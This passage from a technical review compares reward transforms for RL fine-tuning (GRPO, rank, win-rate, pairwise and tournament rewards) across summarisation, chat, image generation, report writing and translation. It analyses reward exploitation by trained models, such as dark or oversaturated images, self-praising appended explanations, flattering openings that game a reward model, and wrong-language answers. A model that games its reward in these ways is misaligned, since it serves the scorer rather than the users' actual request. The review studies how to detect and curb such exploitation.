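They also compared policies at equal raw scores. The table shows the step at which each ranked policy matched GRPO's final raw score on held-out prompts. It also shows each ranked policy's win rate, at that step and at the end of training, against the final GRPO policy. The last column uses a sampling temperature of 0.5.

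| Task | Model | Step at which raw scores matched | Win rate at that step | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.7B | 250 of 500 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 4B | 125 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Summaries | 8B | 100 of 200 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Chat | 4B | 175 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chat | 8B | 125 of 200 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Ranking thus reached about the same raw score and the same judged quality in roughly half to two-thirds of the steps, which is a useful reduction. The larger updates probably explain only part of it. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found without a KL penalty, updates 1.31 times larger would alone reach a given KL in about 76% of the steps.

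At equal raw scores, the ranked policy's win rate was between 0.50 and 0.53, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking reduces exploitation. If ranking produced more real quality per point of raw score, the ranked policy should clearly win. The win rates don't suggest that ranking makes exploitation worse either, at least up to the scores compared. Training beyond those scores improved the win rate by 0 to 6 points.

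GPT-5 compared the two policies with each other, not with the starting model, so its judgments would also not show a decline in both. Choi and colleagues used no gold reward model or human raters to detect one. Having GPT-5 compare the saved checkpoints with the starting model would test for a decline with little extra work.

### Win rates for image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues tested *Pref-GRPO* in a setting where exploitation was visible. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. Training on raw scores from the reward model HPSv2 produced the oversaturated colours described earlier, and image quality collapsed from around step 160. Training with another reward model, UnifiedReward, produced the dark pictures.

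*Pref-GRPO* used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly, as its reward. The resulting model was tested on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what the prompt asked for. It scored 69.46%, compared with 63.62% for the model trained on UnifiedReward's raw scores. The reported gain of 5.84% is in percentage points.

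That comparison changes both the transform and the judge. To separate the two effects, Wang, Li and colleagues trained another model on UnifiedReward's scores after converting them into win rates within each group. The table compares all the versions. GenEval is a second benchmark of prompt-following, and the aesthetic score comes from a model that none of the runs used for training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
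|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

The transform alone added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, 12% of the total gain, and the other 88% came with the new judge. On GenEval, the transform's share was 26%. The 0.70 points may be partly noise, since the untrained FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 in one of the paper's tables and 60.97 in another.

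Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless call relative preferences the key stabilizing factor, because the drift towards dark images was much weaker with win rates from the same scores. Their evidence is a set of sample images. The benchmarks could easily miss such an effect, since a dark picture can still contain everything the prompt asked for. The automatic quality scores seem to have missed it too, since the model trained on raw scores beat the starting model on aesthetic score and on two other quality measures that weren't used in training. Plotting the average brightness of the images over both runs would show how much the transform helped.

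The model trained on win rates finished with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores themselves (3.20 against 3.14), so if win rates did reduce the drift, they didn't do it by holding down the raw score. Choi and colleagues' ranked policies also had higher raw scores. Since GRPO rescales both kinds of reward, the two UnifiedReward runs differed only in how evenly the rewards were spaced within each group, and even spacing may have made training more efficient.

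The paper reports no KL figures for either run, so the small gain could reflect a better quality-KL curve or a different point on the same curve. Five people checked 400 of Gemini's benchmark verdicts, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's in 83% of cases. The five did not compare images from the two runs.

### Pairwise and tournament rewards for text

Trials on text have reported larger gains, but most also change the judge's task. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base on creative writing. They picked a random response from each group as a reference and gave every other response +1 if it beat the reference and −1 otherwise. They used a separate reward model to track both this policy and a GRPO policy trained on ordinary scores. The pairwise policy improved steadily and showed less reward exploitation. Models trained on scores tend to exploit the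 reward by appending long explanations of how well they have met the user's request. However, the pairwise judge also wrote a critique before choosing, so the improvement may not be due to the +1/−1 reward.

*Tournament-GRPO* kept the same judge model but changed the judge's task. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The paper warns that its relative reward can't show whether training has converged, so it uses Deep Research Bench scores instead. The untrained model scored 32.13.

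| Reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Scores for each criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores for each criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs, GRPO | 46.25 | 50.57 |

GRPO with a single score lost all its gains, while the policy trained on win rates kept improving. GDPO, which normalizes each criterion's scores separately before combining them, did as well as the win-rate policy by step 1,100. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, improved slowly but also didn't decline.

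The proposed tournaments avoid comparing every pair. Each round divides the remaining responses into small matches, and only the winners advance. The best of ten tournament settings scored 55.09, but the results varied erratically. With four responses per match, running the tournament one, two, three, four or eight times gave scores of 48.8, 50.0, 42.6, 49.9 and 41.2 at step 600. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of several points may be mostly chance. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so the evaluation could miss any exploitation of that judge's preferences.

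*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used tournaments but standardized the resulting ranks, which removes the difference in scale found in Choi and colleagues' method. On travel planning, its policy beat a fixed set of baseline answers 41.8% of the time. GRPO with ordinary scores won 16.4% of the time, the same as the supervised model from which both started. GRPO training therefore produced almost no improvement that the evaluation could detect, which suggests a weak training signal more than a policy that improved and then exploited its reward.

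The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the tournament judge read the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while the GRPO judge read only the answer. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators. The evaluators agreed with people on 73.9% of verdicts, so the large gap is unlikely to be due only to one judge's preferences.

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward model but normalized its scores with GRPO throughout. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate, using three reward models of the same size. One was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one wrote a separate assessment of each translation, and one read the whole group and ranked it. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's ratings of translations from English, averaged over seven languages, and scores from BLEURT, which compares each translation with a human one.

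| Reward model | Rating | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 65.7 | 57.1 |
| Bradley-Terry | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Separate assessments | 8.2 | 27.5 |
| Group ranking | 83.9 | 64.7 |

Policies trained with either of the first two reward models often answered in English when the task called for another language. Yet on held-out data, the Bradley-Terry model ranked translations almost as accurately as the group-ranking model (82.6% against 83.2%). Reading the candidates together seems to have made an obvious failure easier to penalize. Turning the Bradley-Terry scores into ranks would still have left a reward model that did little to penalize the wrong language.

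### Are ranks inherently robust?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ranks for learned reward models on the grounds that their ordering is trustworthy but their absolute scores are arbitrary. It also says that the advantage of ranks over GRPO grows as the reward model gets noisier. Choi and colleagues' experiments don't test this second claim, because they used two reward models that both did well on a public benchmark and didn't vary their noise.

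A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which GRPO already subtracts. But the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt carries information. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 3 points means a 95% chance of winning, while a lead of 0.01 means a 50.25% chance. Those probabilities may be badly calibrated, but a ranking treats both leads the same.

Whether that helps depends on the group. The table compares two invented groups, one in which a single response has an extreme score and another in which seven responses are nearly tied and one is bad.

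| Place | Raw score, one extreme | GRPO | Raw score, near ties | GRPO | Rank advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +2.63 | 5.06 | +0.40 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.18 | 5.05 | +0.39 | +1.43 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.24 | 5.04 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.31 | 5.03 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.38 | 5.02 | +0.37 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.44 | 5.01 | +0.36 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.51 | 5.00 | +0.36 | −1.43 |
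| 8 | 1 | −0.57 | 1 | −2.65 | −2.00 |

In the group with an extreme score, ranks keep that score from distorting the advantages of the other responses, as their supporters hope. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that a single spurious extreme score inflates GRPO's mean and standard deviation and receives an outsized advantage. GRPO therefore discourages the response that scored 7, the best of the ordinary ones, while ranking strongly encourages it. The extreme response still ranks first, so the policy still learns to produce more like it.

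Ranking does harm in the group with near ties. The response that scored 5.00 is practically as good as the leader, and GRPO encourages both about equally, but ranking pushes the policy away from the 5.00 response and towards the leader. If the reward model adds 0.03 for an opening compliment, a response moves up three places, which raises its advantage by 1.71 under ranking but only about 0.02 under GRPO. GRPO would amplify the compliment too if all eight scores were close, but here the bad response keeps the standard deviation large.

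Choi and colleagues amplify small differences on purpose because they consider even these reliable, which may often be true for a well-trained reward model. A compromise would be to reward each response with the average sigmoid of its lead over each of the others, instead of counting its wins. The seven nearly tied responses would then get rewards between 0.56 and 0.58, and the bad response would get 0.02.

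Wang, Li and colleagues also claim robustness to small biases, and they tested it by reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals are an easy case. If each verdict is reversed with probability p, a response with a true win rate of w gets, on average,

$$p + (1-2p)\,w$$

Setting p to 0.1 squeezes all the win rates towards one half without changing their order, and GRPO's normalization stretches them out again. A judge that always prefers the darker of two similar pictures does change the order, and averaging over more comparisons won't correct it. Yang and colleagues note that any reversed pair in the ranking pushes a GRPO policy in the wrong direction. They also acknowledge that a relative reward can favour the best response in a group even if all of them are poor.

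When an exploit wrongly takes first place in a group of eight, each response it overtakes drops one place and loses 0.57 in rank advantage. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in GRPO, where an exploit's reward distorts the group's mean and standard deviation, so reducing the suspicious response's own advantage afterwards does not repair the advantages of the others. Its method therefore combines bounded advantages with a separate estimate of how reliable each reward is, and applies that estimate before normalizing. In one of its two settings, the estimate comes from an evaluator that doesn't see the grading criteria used in training, so it can give less weight to responses that merely appear to meet them.
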